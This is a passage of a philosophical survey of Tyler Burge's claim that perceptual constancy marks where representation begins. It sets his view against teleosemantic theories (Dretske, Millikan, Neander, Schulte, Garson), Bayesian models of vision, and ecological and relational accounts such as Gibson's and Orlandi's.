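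Vision scientists may use the word "representation" in a thin sense. Springle notes that Burge himself accepts this, since he thinks scientists often apply the word to states that merely register information. She adds that successful models cannot show that vision has the function of representing accurately, because the models presuppose that it does. In a rival approach called active vision, engineers build systems for particular actions. A surveillance camera, for example, can turn to follow a suspect even though nothing in its processing identifies what it is following.

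Bayesian models can also take action into account. In Brainard and Freeman's example of catching a ball, small errors about its size or speed do not matter, and beyond a certain point all errors are equally bad because the catcher drops the ball. How much an error matters depends on the action, but the estimate is still about the ball. The camera's error can be simply the suspect's distance from the centre of the image, whereas the ball's size is not in the image. This suggests why accuracy conditions might matter more where there is a constancy.

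### Whether brains compute with probabilities

Burge cannot use all of Rescorla's argument, because he denies that perception literally makes inferences and would count the assumption that light comes from overhead as a formation principle. Others go further and treat priors as mere wiring. Rescorla takes a prior to be a mental state that assigns probabilities to possible conditions in the world, so the system must be able to represent those conditions. If he is right, the visual system represents some things before there is a percept.

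Real priors would have to exist somewhere in the brain, and neuroscientists have two main proposals for how. In one, each neuron has a preferred value, such as a particular angle, and its firing counts as evidence for that value. Suppose three neurons that prefer 10, 20 and 30 degrees fire 2, 6 and 2 times. The average, weighted by the number of times each fires, is 20 degrees. If all three fire twice as often, the average stays the same but the variance halves, which means the brain is more certain of it. In the other, a neuron's voltage fluctuates, and the brain treats a value as probable if the voltage often corresponds to it. Both are biologically plausible, but Rescorla says that no single theory is well confirmed yet.

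Even if brains carry probabilities, percepts might not be about them. Gross's *Probabilistic Representations in Perception* distinguishes states that are about probabilities from states that have probabilities in their "attitudes". The difference is like that between believing there is a 70 per cent chance of rain and being 70 per cent confident that it will rain. The second option suits Burge better, because a bee could then be more or less certain of a flower's colour without representing anything as abstract as a probability.

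Burge's claim that percepts can be accurate or inaccurate does not depend on whether the visual system represents probabilities. Brainard and Freeman showed that, for some priors, Bayesian estimation in a world without colour gives the same answer as treating the brightest patch as white. A visual system could therefore follow that rule without representing probabilities, as Block suggests. A grey cup under a hidden lamp would still look white to it, and that percept would be inaccurate.

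The harder question for Burge is whether the same evidence supports representation without constancy. People who steer towards a target in virtual reality by keeping track of their own movement often overshoot it. In 2018 Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues explained this by a prior expectation of slow movement, which makes people underestimate how far they have travelled. As their model predicted, people overshot more when the ground gave them less visual information about their speed. The model explains the overshooting by an inaccurate estimate of distance, yet Burge denies that an ant returning to its nest by a similar method represents where the nest is. He can reply that people judge their speed partly by sight, which is already perception. But if a model of this kind were equally successful for an ant that only registered its steps and turns, his own argument from science would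 count against treating constancy as the threshold for representation.

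## The charge that information and function do not suffice for representation

Burge's test for representation is whether a science needs accuracy conditions to explain a state. He uses this test against Dretske and Ruth Millikan, two American philosophers who try to explain representation by information and biological function. Burge calls such accounts deflationary because they reduce representing to carrying information or serving a function, so that bacteria would count as representing, just as people do.

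### Two theories and two bacteria

Dretske begins with indication, his term for carrying information. Suppose a state in an animal indicates that a predator is near, and by chance it comes to trigger flight. Because the state indicates predators, animals with this link survive more often, and natural selection preserves the link. The state now has the function of indicating predators. On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so this one misrepresents when it occurs and no predator is near.

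Millikan looks instead at what the users of a signal do with it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains her approach with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up, which protects them only if there is an eagle. The call therefore means *eagle*, even if clouds and aeroplanes often set it off. In general, a signal's content is the condition under which its users' response achieves the end for which selection favoured that response. The sender and the user can be two animals or two parts of one animal. Philosophers call theories that explain content by function in this way teleosemantics.

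The marine bacteria that steer by tiny magnets have representations on both theories. Their alignment has varied reliably with the direction of oxygen-free water, and selection kept the magnets for that reason, so on Dretske's theory the alignment can represent that direction (or perhaps only magnetic north, which it also indicates). On Millikan's theory, the user of the representation is the machinery that propels the cell. Swimming on keeps the cell alive only if oxygen-free water lies ahead, so the alignment represents oxygen-free water as lying ahead. This representation is false when someone moves the bacterium to the other hemisphere.

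Ganson and colleagues describe a different mechanism by which *E. coli* finds a suitable temperature. Heat changes the shape of receptors in the cell's membrane. This sets off chemical reactions that affect the rotation of its flagella, the filaments it swims with, so that the cell is more likely to change direction where it is too warm or too cold. The receptors indicate temperature and have the function of doing so, and changing direction helps only if the surroundings are unsuitable. Both theories therefore imply that the cell represents its surroundings as too warm or too cold.

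### Whether accuracy explains anything in a bacterium

Burge replies that the chemistry, the correlation with temperature and the benefit to the cell already explain everything the cell does. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, quotes his claim that adding accuracy conditions in such cases "gains no empirical traction". Rescorla likewise says that biochemists can explain how the magnetic bacterium swims into oxygen and dies, and that calling its alignment inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation.

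Artiga objects that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. An explanation in one set of terms makes another superfluous only if the two are independent. If the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion, explaining a burst balloon by that motion does not show that temperature played no part. Teleosemantics likewise claims that representing something *is* having a certain function. If that is true, explaining the bacterium's path by functions already explains it by what the bacterium represents.

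This is a good reply, because it shows that Burge cannot refute the identity by pointing out that functions explain the behaviour. But his opponents still have to establish the identity, and they cannot do so just by pointing out that it would rescue their explanation. They need cases in which content helps explain behaviour.

Artiga gives several examples in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*. Male moths fly into pheromone traps that contain no female, so females are not among the causes actually present. Ants carry dead nest mates out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals, and when experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Other insects recognise their dead by different chemicals, or perhaps by touch, and the common feature of these mechanisms is that they detect corpses. In crickets, a nerve cell that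 responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats makes the insect steer away. Researchers looking for the firing pattern that carried the signal found that bursts predicted the turn and isolated spikes did not.

Burge could accept all of this but describe it without appealing to representation. He could say that the moth's response evolved because the pheromone usually came from females, that the ants' mechanisms share the function of removing corpses, and that the researchers could have asked which firing pattern *causes* the turn. Artiga would answer that these redescriptions mention exactly the functions that make something a representation. The two sides agree about how the insects work and what their mechanisms are for, but disagree about whether those facts are enough for accuracy conditions.

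A liberal has to count a great many things as representations. Kim Sterelny, a critic of simple versions of teleosemantics, objects that saliva would represent food, since the salivary glands produce it and it prepares the digestive system for a meal. Another critic, Peter Schulte, gives the example of vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases when the blood becomes too concentrated and that makes the kidneys retain water. Artiga suggests excluding saliva by requiring that a signal be arbitrary, meaning that some other state could have done its job. But he accepts that the hormone is a representation, pointing out that physiologists already call hormones signals.

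Millikan thinks that simple detectors count as representations "in the way zero is a number", as a limiting case. Artiga goes further and counts them as full representations, which differ from beliefs in structure, consciousness and number of uses. Burge objects that calling detectors representations blurs a real difference between registering and perceiving. Vicente replies, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, that the difference could be one of degree or complexity. Even if it is a difference in kind, both kinds could be biological. Perceptual systems, unlike bacteria, use formation principles to recover distal causes, but doing so could still be a biological function.

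### False alarms and the "root mismatch"

Burge argues that biological function does not suffice for representation. Biological functions concern survival and reproduction, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and what the state is about. That relation does not itself feed or protect an animal. Selection acts on what the state causes the animal to do, so a state can be wrong and still succeed biologically. An animal that flees from every nearby sound will usually be wrong that there is danger, but it may live longer than a more discerning one. Burge calls this a "root mismatch" between error and biological failure.

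False alarms alone do not prove the point. Suppose glancing at the sky lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit and ignoring an eagle lowers it by 1,000. If only one eagle call in a hundred is true, responding to all hundred loses 100 units but prevents a loss of 1,000. The whole benefit comes from the one true call. Papineau concludes that the call performs its function only when it is true, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg although almost none do.

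A false belief that leads to success by luck does not fulfill its function either. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey heads for a stream that has dried up and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief about the stream has not fulfilled its function. Likewise, an insect's camouflage does not fulfill its function when a child laughs at the insect and frightens off a bird.

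Burge also has a harder case, in which false alarms do some good because running away so often makes the animal stronger and more agile. Papineau answers the problem of useful errors by saying that one state can have two functions. If people's inflated ideas of their own popularity keep them enterprising, these beliefs serve one function by being false, but their content is fixed by their ordinary function of guiding people to what they want. A simple animal may have no wants that could single out one function in this way. A defender would have to say that the specific function of the flight system is escape and that exercise is a further benefit. That seems reasonable, but it requires a judgement about what the system is for, which the history of selection alone may not settle.

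Burge's argument also depends on a strict idea of function. In *The Function of Perception*, Graham reconstructs the argument step by step and rejects the premise that a capacity can be a function only if it furthers fitness in itself. Survival and reproduction pass this test trivially, but biologists assign functions to parts of the body for what they contribute along with other parts. Pumping blood is the heart's function, even though it would not keep an animal alive if the lungs did not work. Accurate vision likewise helps an animal only because the animal acts on what it sees. Graham quotes textbooks by vision scientists who say that vision evolved to be accurate.

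Burge could answer that pumping is something the heart *does*, while accuracy is not an effect of a percept. Vicente uses Dretske's theory to address this point. When selection recruits a state to trigger flight because it indicates danger, the state acquires the functions of causing flight and indicating danger. Similarly, a temperature sensor acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone builds it into a thermostat. The nervous animal's detector can then succeed in causing flight while failing to indicate danger. The mismatch Burge describes is therefore real, but it is between two biological functions.

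A smaller mismatch remains when a percept serves its purpose but is slightly inaccurate. Someone who sees a chair as slightly too narrow may still walk round it without trouble, though a psychologist would record an error. Burge told Muñoz-Suárez that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". A teleosemanticist can reply that people use perceived width for many tasks, some of them delicate, so selection favoured systems that kept the error small. This reply works well for a percept with many uses, but less well for a detector with only one, because any state that is good enough for that task counts as correct.

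### Whether psychology needs support from biology

In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge blames attempts to explain representation by function on a "narrow view of science", which treats psychological terms as suspect until someone translates them into the terms of physics, chemistry or biology. He replies that vision science became rigorous in the 1970s without any such translation, and that it now explains more than many theories in biology do. He considers it naturalistic because it follows scientific method and invokes no miracles.

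This removes one motive for reduction, but it does not show that reduction is impossible. Vicente points out that we can ask how the sciences fit together without finding the mind mysterious. One sensible way to find out is to test whether the properties in one science are nothing but properties in another. Papineau has a further reason to seek a reduction. A sentence has its meaning because people interpret it, but if their thoughts also needed interpreting, the explanation would never end. Teleosemantics stops the regress by treating interpretation as action, so that a monkey interprets a call by looking up. Burge can decline to give such an account, but then he has to explain in another way how a percept can be wrong.

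Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, argues that Burge's discussion leaves this part unfinished. Burge uses biology and psychology to rule out some candidates for what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly, such as light rays and detached moments of the fly's life. He thinks the frog probably represents a moving body of a certain size and shape. But a carefully arranged row of stationary objects might look to the frog like one moving body. Burge still has to explain why the frog does not represent *moving body or row of stationary objects*, which would make it right in both cases. Survival does not settle this, because either content would lead to the same meals in the frog's normal habitat.

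Altschul tries to complete the answer from Burge's anti-individualism by comparing two perceivers with different histories. Fred lives in a world like ours, where a sharp edge in the image usually marks a change in the surface and a fuzzy one usually marks a shadow. Twin Fred comes from a world where the reverse is true. Someone secretly brings him here, and he and Fred look at a pavement where the surface changes at a sharp edge. Given their histories, Fred should correctly see a change in the surface, while Twin Fred should wrongly see a uniform surface in shadow. But if each represented *change in the surface or misleading shadow*, both would be right, and their histories would make no difference. Anti-individualism therefore rules out the disjunctive content.

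The argument shows that Burge's theory is consistent on this point, not that it is true. Someone who accepts disjunctive contents can reject the verdict about Twin Fred. The argument also does not give Burge an advantage over his rivals. Altschul allows that Millikan might use the same argument, and Papineau thinks teleosemantics avoids the problem because it makes content depend on what makes the response succeed rather than on what causes the signal.

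### Instinct and the work that content does

Ganson and colleagues use Burge's own explanatory test against him. They borrow Dretske's distinction between having a meaning and having effects because of that meaning. For example, when an opera singer in a café belts out "coffee please", a glass shatters and a waiter brings coffee. The waiter responds to what the words mean, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant.

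On this view, *E. coli* is like the glass. If its surroundings changed so that its receptor states no longer indicated heat, the cell would still respond to those states in the same way. A rat that learns that white walls in a maze lead to food, and grey ones do not, can be more like the waiter. It starts to follow the white walls but would stop if they no longer led to food, so its behaviour depends on what the sight of white indicates.

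An insect with lightness constancy could pick out pale flowers in sun and shade and instinctively land on them. If a change in the lighting made its visual state an unreliable sign of pale surfaces, the insect would still land whenever the state occurred. Ganson and colleagues accept that constancy helps explain how such an animal discriminates so well and that its state has a meaning, but they deny that the meaning explains the landing. If they are right, constancy is not sufficient for the kind of representation Burge wants, in which content is indispensable to the explanation.

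Burge argues against Dretske that representation cannot begin with learning, because the best theories of learning presuppose representation. The rat must already see the wall as white to learn anything about white walls. That seems correct, but it does not answer the objection about instinct. A state might have content before learning but affect behaviour because of that content only after learning.

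A better answer is that vision science mainly explains percepts rather than movements. Gilchrist's anchoring rule, for example, explains how light a surface looks, whatever the viewer does next. Representational content would explain why the insect treats a pale flower in the shade like a pale flower in the sun, and why a grey flower under a hidden lamp deceives it. The fixed link from percept to landing is a separate matter. This answer keeps to Burge's original argument, but insects cannot report what they see, so our evidence for the percept is the landing itself. A critic can therefore ask why a description of the mechanism and its usual success would not explain the landing equally well.

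Artiga answers the charge differently, by rejecting Dretske's test, which involves a hypothetical change so recent that selection has had no time to act. A learned response would also persist if the animal had no time to learn, so the test does not separate learning from instinct. Over many generations, insects whose visual states no longer indicated pale flowers would stop landing. What the state indicated in the past therefore explains why it now causes landing. Dretske doubted that selection can explain why organisms have their traits, rather than just how common those traits are, but Artiga reports that most philosophers now think it can explain how kinds of traits arise. Todd Ganson himself defended a role for representations in inflexible behaviour in 2020.

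Burge cannot easily accept this help, because the same reasoning applies to *E. coli*. Its receptors control its flagella because their states indicated temperature in the past. If such a history is enough for content to help explain the insect's behavior, it is enough for the bacterium's too, and constancy no longer marks where representation begins.

He might instead appeal to the variety of uses that a percept can have. Papineau discusses Paul Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu approach anything red, which leads them up hills at sunrise and away from the predators that hunt them at dawn. If their red-sensitive state does nothing else, Papineau sees little wrong with saying that it represents safety from predators. If the state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, it would make more sense to say that it represents red, since all these activities require detecting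 red. A percept of a pale surface could likewise guide feeding, hiding and navigation, and its content would explain why one state serves them all. But content's explanatory role would then depend partly on flexible use, and an animal could have constancy without using its percepts flexibly.

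## Teleosemantic theories that make constancy part of content

A teleosemanticist can deny that bacteria have representations. In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) adopts some of Burge's ideas about what distinguishes perception, but explains perceptual content by biological function, which Burge considers impossible. On Schulte's theory, a sensory state represents something only if a constancy mechanism produces that state. If *E. coli* has no such mechanism, its receptor states represent nothing, and Burge cannot object that the theory applies too widely.

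Schulte thinks constancy also solves an older problem for teleosemantics, that of explaining why perception is about things in the world and not about their effects on the senses. If it served only to answer Burge, the proposal would look ad hoc.

### The worm and its image

T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain become active when something small and elongated moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and the toad then tries to catch it. The cells' activity seems to be about the worm. But the worm affects the cells only through the light it reflects, the worm-shaped image on the toad's retina and the signals in the optic nerve. Since each of these also causes the activity, why isn't the activity about the image?

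Philosophers call this the distality problem. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates it from a second problem. Even if we agree that the activity is about the worm, we still have to say whether it presents the worm as a worm, as food, or just as something small, elongated and moving.

Correlation does not help show that the cells represent the worm rather than the image, because they usually correlate at least as well with the image. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that even recent informational theories get distality wrong. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, tested eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, and 240 hybrids of them. Some solved the distality problem and some solved the disjunction problem, but none solved both.

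On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers a toad's snapping represents food rather than a retinal image, because snapping succeeds in the usual way only if there is food in front of the toad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports a common objection that this conflicts with theories of vision, which normally hold that an animal represents a thing's surface features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the thing is nourishing. Karen Neander wanted a theory that respects this order, so she looked at what produces the state instead of what uses it.

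### Neander's asymmetry

Neander argues that sensory systems have the function of producing inner states that are caused by, and in some ways resemble, the things they refer to. To find out which of the worm's properties the toad's cells respond to, she asks what would have happened if those properties had not occurred together. A cardboard strip of the right shape, moving in the right way, would also have activated the cells, but food of the wrong shape would not have. So the cells' activity means roughly *something small and elongated moving lengthwise*.

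This does not yet exclude the image. The toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to light, and Neander accepts that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, the system has both functions. She adds an asymmetry: selection favoured responding to the image because this was a means of responding to the thing in front of the toad, not the other way round. Garson puts the point in terms of information. The image carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the image, since a worm behind the toad produces no image.

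Schulte's objection uses an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. Responding to red was a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad's state means *potassium-rich snack*. But Neander wanted perception to represent surface features.

Ordinary food doesn't raise this problem, because a worm's nutritional value does not cause its shape. But the insect's potassium causes its colour, so the potassium lies further back on the same causal chain as the light and the image. A rule that prefers the more distant cause has no obvious stopping point. Neander could accept that such a toad sees potassium, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schulte thinks her theory arguably has similar consequences for real cases, including smell.

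### Schulte's three conditions

In a 2018 paper, Schulte keeps Neander's idea of a function to respond but replaces her asymmetry with three conditions. First, the state must come from a constancy mechanism. Second, its content is the most natural of its normal causes, which are causes of the type that was at work when selection favoured the system. Third, if several normal causes tie as the most natural, the content is the most immediate of these.

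The toad's cells respond to a centimetre-high object whether it is near or far, so the object is present each time but its retinal image varies. Schulte therefore concludes that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object and not to any particular image.

This depends on toads having size constancy. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes cells in the midbrains of frogs and toads that seem to be selective for the sizes of objects. But an animal can hunt by sight without size constancy. In *Small or far away?*, the image size that drew the most strikes from praying mantises was larger for more distant prey. If the mantises had preferred one real size, it would have been smaller. If toads also lacked size constancy, Schulte would need to find some other constancy in them.

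The second condition excludes a disjunction of retinal images. Even if no single image is present every time the cells are active, the retina always has one or another of the images that activate them. Schulte rules out this disjunction as the content by taking the content to be the "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause". Being a centimetre high is a single property, so it is less disjunctive than the long list of images.

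In the case of the red insect, neither redness nor potassium is disjunctive, but redness is the more immediate cause, so by the third condition the toad's state means *red*. The order of the conditions matters because the retinal image is a more immediate cause than either, and perception would be about the retina if immediacy came before naturalness.

### Dretske's many routes

Dretske had tried something similar in 1986, starting from magnetic bacteria. Their magnets indicate oxygen-free water only by indicating magnetic north, and nothing makes it their function to indicate one rather than the other. Dretske concluded that a creature with a single way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

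Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one produces the same inner state. The state indicates neither the snake's look nor its rattle, because each can produce it without the other. It seems to indicate the snake, but it also indicates the disjunction *snake look or snake sound*. Dretske therefore adds that the animal must be able to learn new signs. If the rat can come to recognise snakes by smell, and later by something else, the list of triggers is open-ended, so no fixed disjunction can be what the state means throughout the rat's life.

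The toad meets the first half of this condition, since many retinal patterns lead to the same activity. It meets the second half if new signs of prey can come to activate the same cells. Toads adjust their hunting with experience, but that experience might change only what happens after the cells respond.

Another drawback of the requirement is that an innate perceptual system that could not learn new signs would have no definite content, however well it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation anyway.

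### Garson's case for Dretske

Garson thinks Dretske's theory is still better than Schulte's, and gives three reasons. One is that Schulte has not argued for requiring constancy. His argument relies only on the fact that many kinds of stimulation lead to one state, and a constancy mechanism is only one way to achieve this. The rat's snake detector is another, and it combines several senses, whereas each of the standard constancies belongs to a single sense. Garson compares Schulte to someone who hears an argument that knowledge requires true belief and offers the same argument to show that it requires *justified* true belief.

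Schulte could reply that he is trying to explain only perception, a narrower task than Dretske's. Garson considers this reply but prefers the more general theory, other things being equal, because it may reveal what different kinds of representation have in common.

A better reason for the restriction is that constancy separates similar inputs as well as grouping different ones. A speck 0.6 millimetres high and less than 2 centimetres away fills 2 degrees of the toad's view, and so does a centimetre-high object about 29 centimetres away. A toad with size constancy has to treat the two differently although their images are the same size. Two detectors wired to a single switch only group inputs, and a bacterium could have those, for instance if it sensed light as well as magnetism. Anyone who doubts that such a bacterium represents anything has a reason to require constancy. This is Burge's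 reason, and Garson is right that the argument about distality does not supply it.

The charge that the naturalness condition is ad hoc is harder to assess. Garson agrees that the toad's state is not about a disjunction of images, but says Schulte merely stipulates this, whereas Dretske points to a fact about certain animals. In Schulte's defence, philosophers also use naturalness for other purposes. David Lewis, for example, appealed to it to explain how words in general refer to one thing and not another.

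Dretske's solution is also less complete than it looks, because at any given moment the rat has a finite list of triggers. Garson replies that content follows function, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to any such list. The relevant mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits. This reply excludes every particular list, but "whatever stimuli the learning recruits" still describes stimuli, not snakes. To bring in snakes, Garson has to add that learning recruits these stimuli *because* they are signs of snakes, which is very close to Neander's asymmetry. That may not trouble Garson, who recommends inserting Dretske's solution into Neander's theory.

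Garson's remaining objection is only to Schulte's labelling the red insect case a version of the distality problem, since everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect and the only question is which of the insect's properties it represents. This is fair if we classify the problems by the object represented, but potassium is a more distant cause than redness if we classify them by position on the causal chain. Either way, Schulte needs a rule to choose between redness and potassium, and Garson finds the one Schulte offers plausible.

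In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that Garson's criticisms miss their target and that the Dretskean alternative fails. He calls its two difficulties the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. The first could arise because some perceptual systems may never recruit new triggers. The second could arise when, for example, a rat learns to detect snakes by smell. Its snake detector arguably gains a new function, so what the state means might change each time the rat learns a new cue.

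### Balthazar's objection from the brightest patch

Garson and Schulte both assume that the varying stimulations in a perceptual constancy have nothing in common except that they belong to the same disjunction. Balthazar denies this, citing the rule that the brightest region in view counts as white.

A visual system that follows the rule responds to white paper in the same way in sunlight and indoors, so it has constancy. The paper's luminance differs between the two settings, but in both the paper produces *the brightest region of the image*. This property of the stimulation is not a disjunction, and it is present every time the system correctly sees white.

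The system's response follows the brightest region in the image even when the surface there is not white. If a hidden lamp makes a grey cup the brightest thing in view, for example, the system mistakenly responds to the cup. By Schulte's own standard, then, the system has at least as much of a function to respond to the image as to the surface.

One could reply that such a crude system does not represent anything. Balthazar answers that more realistic models of constancy also work by finding some feature of the stimulation that usually goes with the distal property. For example, if the toad's visual system combines the angle an object fills with a signal about distance, a small angle far away and a large angle close by can both give a height of one centimetre. All the patterns that activate the cells then have in common that they give the same result in this calculation.

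Any mechanism that works on present stimulation alone must respond to something that the different patterns of stimulation share, even if this is only the property of setting off the mechanism. Constancy alone therefore never excludes the stimulation as the content. The shared feature must also be less natural than the distal property, and "the brightest region" does not seem unnatural. If the two are equally natural, Schulte's third condition makes the image the content because it is the more immediate cause, which is worse for his theory than indefinite content.

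### Whether surface colour is more natural

The obvious defence is that whiteness belongs to a surface by itself, whereas being the brightest region is a relation to other regions. Balthazar replies that relations can be perfectly natural, as spatial distances are, and that the chemistry of colour shows that it is relational too.

Many objects have their colours because their electrons absorb some of the light. An electron can absorb a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant higher one. If the gaps in a material are 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts, it absorbs light at around those energies and lets the rest through. Absorption thus depends on the difference between two energy levels, just as the rule about the brightest region uses the difference between two luminances.

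One might object that the relevant property is the surface's reflectance, a single disposition whatever the chemistry behind it. Balthazar answers that many different things can give an object such a disposition, including the energies of its electrons, the vibration of its molecules and tiny structures that make light waves interfere. Reflectance might then be as disjunctive as the list of retinal images. Philosophers disagree about whether having many different bases makes a property unnatural, so Balthazar claims only that the surface property is not clearly more natural.

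The chemical part of the objection seems weaker than the part about the brightest region. It depends on describing the surface in terms of electrons but the image only as a pattern of luminance. Lights with many different mixtures of wavelengths can have the same luminance, so the image also has many physical bases. If we compare the two at the same level of detail, reflectance need not be less natural. The argument from chemistry also does not apply to size, since a worm's height does not depend on how its electrons absorb light. But Schulte needs the distal property to be *more* natural than the image, not just equally natural.

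Neander's asymmetry handles this case better. Selection favoured responding to the brightest region because this was a way of responding to white surfaces. The reverse is not true, whichever property is more natural. Some critics, including Artiga, question whether the asymmetry is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory, though Schulte thinks it is. It is still unclear where to stop, since if selection favoured responding to redness because this was a way of responding to potassium, the same reasoning would make potassium the content.

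Constancy might be more useful at this end of the chain. The toad's visual system may have parts that serve to offset changes in distance or lighting, which alter the stimulation without altering the insect. It has no part that serves to offset changes in how potassium is related to redness, as when a different diet also turns the insect red. A teleosemanticist could therefore say that content extends along the chain exactly as far as the system has the function of correcting for intervening changes. The toad's state would then mean *red*, and seeing white would be about the surface. This proposal still needs Neander's "because" to explain why comparing luminances serves to correct for lighting and not just to find the brightest region. But it gives constancy a role in fixing content without requiring a ranking of properties by naturalness.

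### Constancy without irreducibility

Someone can therefore accept Burge's threshold without accepting his opposition to reduction. Schulte's definition of constancy does not use the word "represent", and his notion of function comes from biology, so his theory does not assume what it is meant to explain. He also questions whether Burge's own combination of views is coherent. The views are at least in tension, because Burge treats constancy as the point at which scientific explanations start to require accuracy conditions but denies that constancy and function together could account for those conditions.

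This does not prove the reduction correct. Burge can still object that a state can perform its function without being accurate. The toad's case gives him some support, since choosing between the worm and its image has required extra principles each time. But he would have to explain that choice himself, and his appeal to the causal history of a species relies on much the same facts as Neander's account.

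Teleosemantics also gives Burge little independent support for his threshold. A bacterium's receptors have the function of responding to something too, so the added constancy condition excludes them, rather than the theory of content. To make constancy the threshold for all representation, not just perception, Schulte has to add that other kinds of representation depend on sensory ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rival condition from Patrick Butlin, which requires an "active consumer", a system in which one process generates behaviour and another coordinates it with conditions in the environment. Butlin's condition is also meant to keep teleosemantics from being too liberal, but an animal could meet it without having any constancies.

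## Enactive, ecological and relational accounts of constancy

Teleosemanticists agree with Burge that percepts have content but disagree with him about what gives them that content. Several other groups accept that a cup still looks white in the shade but deny that this shows representation. Some think vision works differently from how Burge describes it, and experiments can test this. Others accept much the same mechanisms and disagree with him largely about what should count as a representation.

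### Size from the horizon

According to James Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, vision seems to face an underdetermination problem only because psychologists consider one static image at a time. When an animal moves, most of the pattern of light at its eyes changes, but some features, which Gibson called invariants, stay the same. Invariants belong to the stimulation, not to the visual system's response. If an invariant reliably accompanies a distal property, the animal can detect the property by detecting the invariant, without adding assumptions about the scene.

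The horizon provides an example. On flat ground the line of sight to the horizon is level, so the horizon crosses every upright object at the viewer's eye height. Suppose the viewer's eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and a post 2.4 metres high stands 10 metres away. If she traced the post on an upright pane of glass one metre in front of her, the tracing would extend 16 centimetres below the horizon and 8 above, so its whole length would be 1.5 times the part below the horizon. With the post 20 metres away, the lengths would be 8 and 4 centimetres, and the ratio would still be 1.5. The ratio does not depend on distance, and it gives the post's height as 1.5 times her eye height of 1.6 metres, or 2.4 metres.

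Some evidence suggests that people use this kind of information. *Relative size perception at a distance is best at eye level* reports three experiments in a hallway and one outdoors, in which people judged relative size more accurately when the objects were near eye level. This implies that they used something other than perceived distance. They may have used the horizon itself, or only a rough idea of where it was, combined with a rule of thumb about height in the visual field.

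The ratio has limits, though. Eye height changes whenever someone sits down or climbs a step, so a viewer who wants to know whether she can reach the top of the post has to allow for the change too. Bingham (1993), in *Perceiving the size of trees*, examined whether the horizon could explain how people judge the heights of tree silhouettes with images of the same size. Large trees differ in shape from small ones, and Bingham has argued that people rely more on these familiar shapes than on the horizon.

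The ratio also fails for things that do not stand on the ground. A board 1.2 metres high, hanging 5 metres away with its lower edge 80 centimetres up, makes the same tracing as the post, so the ratio gives twice its real height. Gibson would tell the viewer to move. If she steps forward a metre, the lower edge of the board drops to 20 centimetres below the horizon on the glass, while the patch of ground it seemed to touch drops only to about 18 centimetres, so the two no longer line up. But this reveals the board's position only if the board is stationary.

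So the light specifies size only where certain regularities hold, and a visual system that uses the light has to fit those regularities. Burge would call that a formation principle. Since he denies that the system represents its formation principles, he and Gibson are closer here than they appear. An experimenter could test Gibson's mechanism by lowering the horizon in a virtual scene until the post's tracing extended 12 centimetres above it and 12 below. If people use the ratio, the post should look 3.2 metres high. That result would support Gibson's account of how people see size. But people would be seeing an illusion, and Burge would ask how to explain an illusion without saying that the percept is inaccurate.

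### Biases as wiring

The philosopher Nico Orlandi accepts that percepts are representations but denies that vision uses representations to produce them. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi asks why a Bayesian model of the shaded disc compares only a bump with a dent, when endlessly many other scenes would fit the image. An assumption about overhead light is too general to single out these two, and the system also has to apply its prior about convex shapes rather than, say, one about horizontal edges. Only the incoming signal seems able to select the hypotheses and the prior. But if the signal can reduce endless possibilities to two, Orlandi sees no reason it could not reduce them to one. On this view, the visual system's wiring reflects the fact that, in our world, images like this usually come from bumps.

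The last step needs more support. The image fits a dent as well as a bump, so the signal favours the bump only in a system that already reflects how common bumps and dents are. Orlandi calls the feature responsible a bias, and Rescorla calls it a prior. The difference would be more than verbal if a single stored assumption affected several kinds of judgement and changed with experience. The experiment in which touch changed the assumed direction of light, and with it judgements of both shape and lightness, suggests that this happens, although experience can also change wiring.

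In *Vision and abstraction*, Mole and Zhao (2015) try to refute Orlandi with an experiment that Jiaying Zhao and colleagues ran on 56 students. Each student saw 400 arrays of coloured discs, for a second each. For half the students, the colours came in fixed pairs. For example, a red disc always had a blue one immediately to its right. For the others, a red disc could have any colour beside it. After a break of about two minutes, a single disc appeared for a tenth of a second, and three seconds later the students pointed to where it had been. Those who had seen fixed pairs pointed slightly towards where the missing partner would have been, though they showed no awareness of any rule.

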